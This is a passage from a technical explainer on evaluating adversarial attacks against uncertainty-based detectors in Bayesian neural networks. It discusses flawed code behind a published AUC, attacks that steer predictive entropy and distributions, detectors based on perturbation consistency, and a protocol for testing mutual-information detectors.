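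Feng and colleagues found coding errors that had made mutual information look useful. One was the leak of batch statistics between groups of images, described earlier. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ranged from 0 to 255. The clipping destroyed most of each picture and made the noisy images look alike, and the BNN had very little epistemic uncertainty about them.

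To see how much clipping could matter, suppose half the mixture consists of noisy images that always have lower mutual information than adversarial ones, and the detector can't tell clean images from adversarial ones at all. The AUC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, slightly above the published 0.73.

Correcting only the normalisation strengthened the effect of the clipping, which would have made the detector look even better. With these errors and the double softmax corrected, selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, and mutual information did no better than total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues did not publish a corrected AUC, so the 0.73 has no direct replacement.

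### Steering the predictive distribution

PGD+ pushes entropy in one direction. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a target for the averaged prediction instead. Their first attack moves an average μ(x′), such as the vector of class probabilities, towards a target G*:

minimise ‖μ(x′) − G*‖²

To raise the entropy of the prediction for a digit, the attack uses a target G* that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. The gradient is 2(μ − G*)ᵀ∇μ, a product of two averages. Arce and colleagues estimate μ and ∇μ from separate sets of samples, because reusing one set would correlate their errors and bias the product.

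The second attack steers the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution π_A by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

minimise KL( π_A(y) ‖ p(y | x′, D) )

If π_A puts all its probability on class c, this becomes −log p(c | x′, D), the loss of an ordinary attack that targets class c. The gradient is a ratio of two posterior averages, so a plain estimate from a few draws is biased. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates made with different numbers of draws. On a fixed ensemble, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly, though only for that ensemble.

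They tested both attacks on a small variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST. The foreign images were letters from the notMNIST dataset. Without an attack, the BNN's predictions had higher entropy on the letters than on the digits. Perturbations with an L₂ length of 0.5, which is only 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels, raised the entropy on the digits so much that the BNN became nearly useless for telling the datasets apart. Lowering the entropy on the letters was harder, but perturbations of the same length also nearly removed the difference.

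This is strong evidence against detectors based on total entropy, at least for a network this small, but it doesn't show how well detectors based on mutual information work. An attack can make the averaged prediction uniform by making every draw's prediction uniform, which gives zero mutual information, or by making different draws confidently predict different classes, which gives high mutual information.

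Arce and colleagues also use the name PGD+ in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, but their second phase raises entropy on images from the training dataset. The attack takes 25 steps against the label, then 25 steps that increase entropy. At an L₂ radius of 2, an undefended BNN on MNIST kept 6 per cent accuracy under PGD and 53 per cent under this PGD+. Raising entropy moves an image back towards the boundary between classes, which probably returned many images to their correct label. A PGD+ result is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether the second phase raises or lowers uncertainty.

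### Other recent attacks and detectors

Detectors that don't depend on posterior draws have had similar trouble with attackers who know about them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score that measures how stable a network's decision is under small perturbations. Against ordinary PGD at a radius of 4/255, the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.105 for the network's confidence. When the attack also optimized for stable decisions, the score's AUC fell to 0.09. But the attack changed fewer labels as its objective put more weight on stability.

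*USAD* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a statistical test that compares the uncertainty of a batch of inputs with that of clean data. The test reportedly withstands an adaptive attack and works with batches as small as ten images. Its task is easier than that of a detector that must assess each image alone.

An attacker can also change the posterior itself. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that raise or lower a Bayesian model's uncertainty by deleting and duplicating training examples. Every deterministic version of the model would come from the altered posterior, so attacking inputs does not test for such poisoning.

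### Choosing a version for each kind of detector

The right deterministic version depends on what the detector measures.

| Quantity the detector uses | Deterministic version | Role of the posterior-mean network |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, or the probability of the top class | Fixed ensemble | Finding a wrong label to start from |
| Mutual information, or variance between draws | Fixed ensemble, preferably as large as the one the BNN predicts with | Finding a wrong label to start from |
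| Stability of the label under small input changes | Posterior-mean network or fixed ensemble | A first test of the detector, to repeat on the BNN |

Smith and Gal show that the variance of the class probabilities is the leading term in an expansion of the mutual information. Both are zero for a single network. Detectors based on these measures remain important in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), for example, found that mutual information was the best of the epistemic measures it compared for detecting images from another dataset.

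*Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) trains a second model to estimate a deterministic classifier's uncertainty, so the estimate is not fixed at zero. This could give an attacker a usable gradient, but the evaluator would be attacking a learned estimate and would still need to test the resulting images on the BNN's own detector.

To attack mutual information, an evaluator can first find a perturbation that makes the label wrong, as TransferPGD+ does, then lower

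H( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

on K fixed draws, keeping only perturbations for which the averaged label stays wrong. The attack may make only those K draws agree, so the final test needs fresh draws.

That test also needs a rejection threshold. The evaluator can choose one that rejects, for example, 5 per cent of a separate set of clean images, using the same number of draws as the BNN uses in practice. An attack succeeds if, on fresh draws, the label is wrong and the uncertainty is below the threshold. A second attack should try to push the uncertainty of correctly classified images above the threshold, because a detector that rejects most good inputs is of little use.
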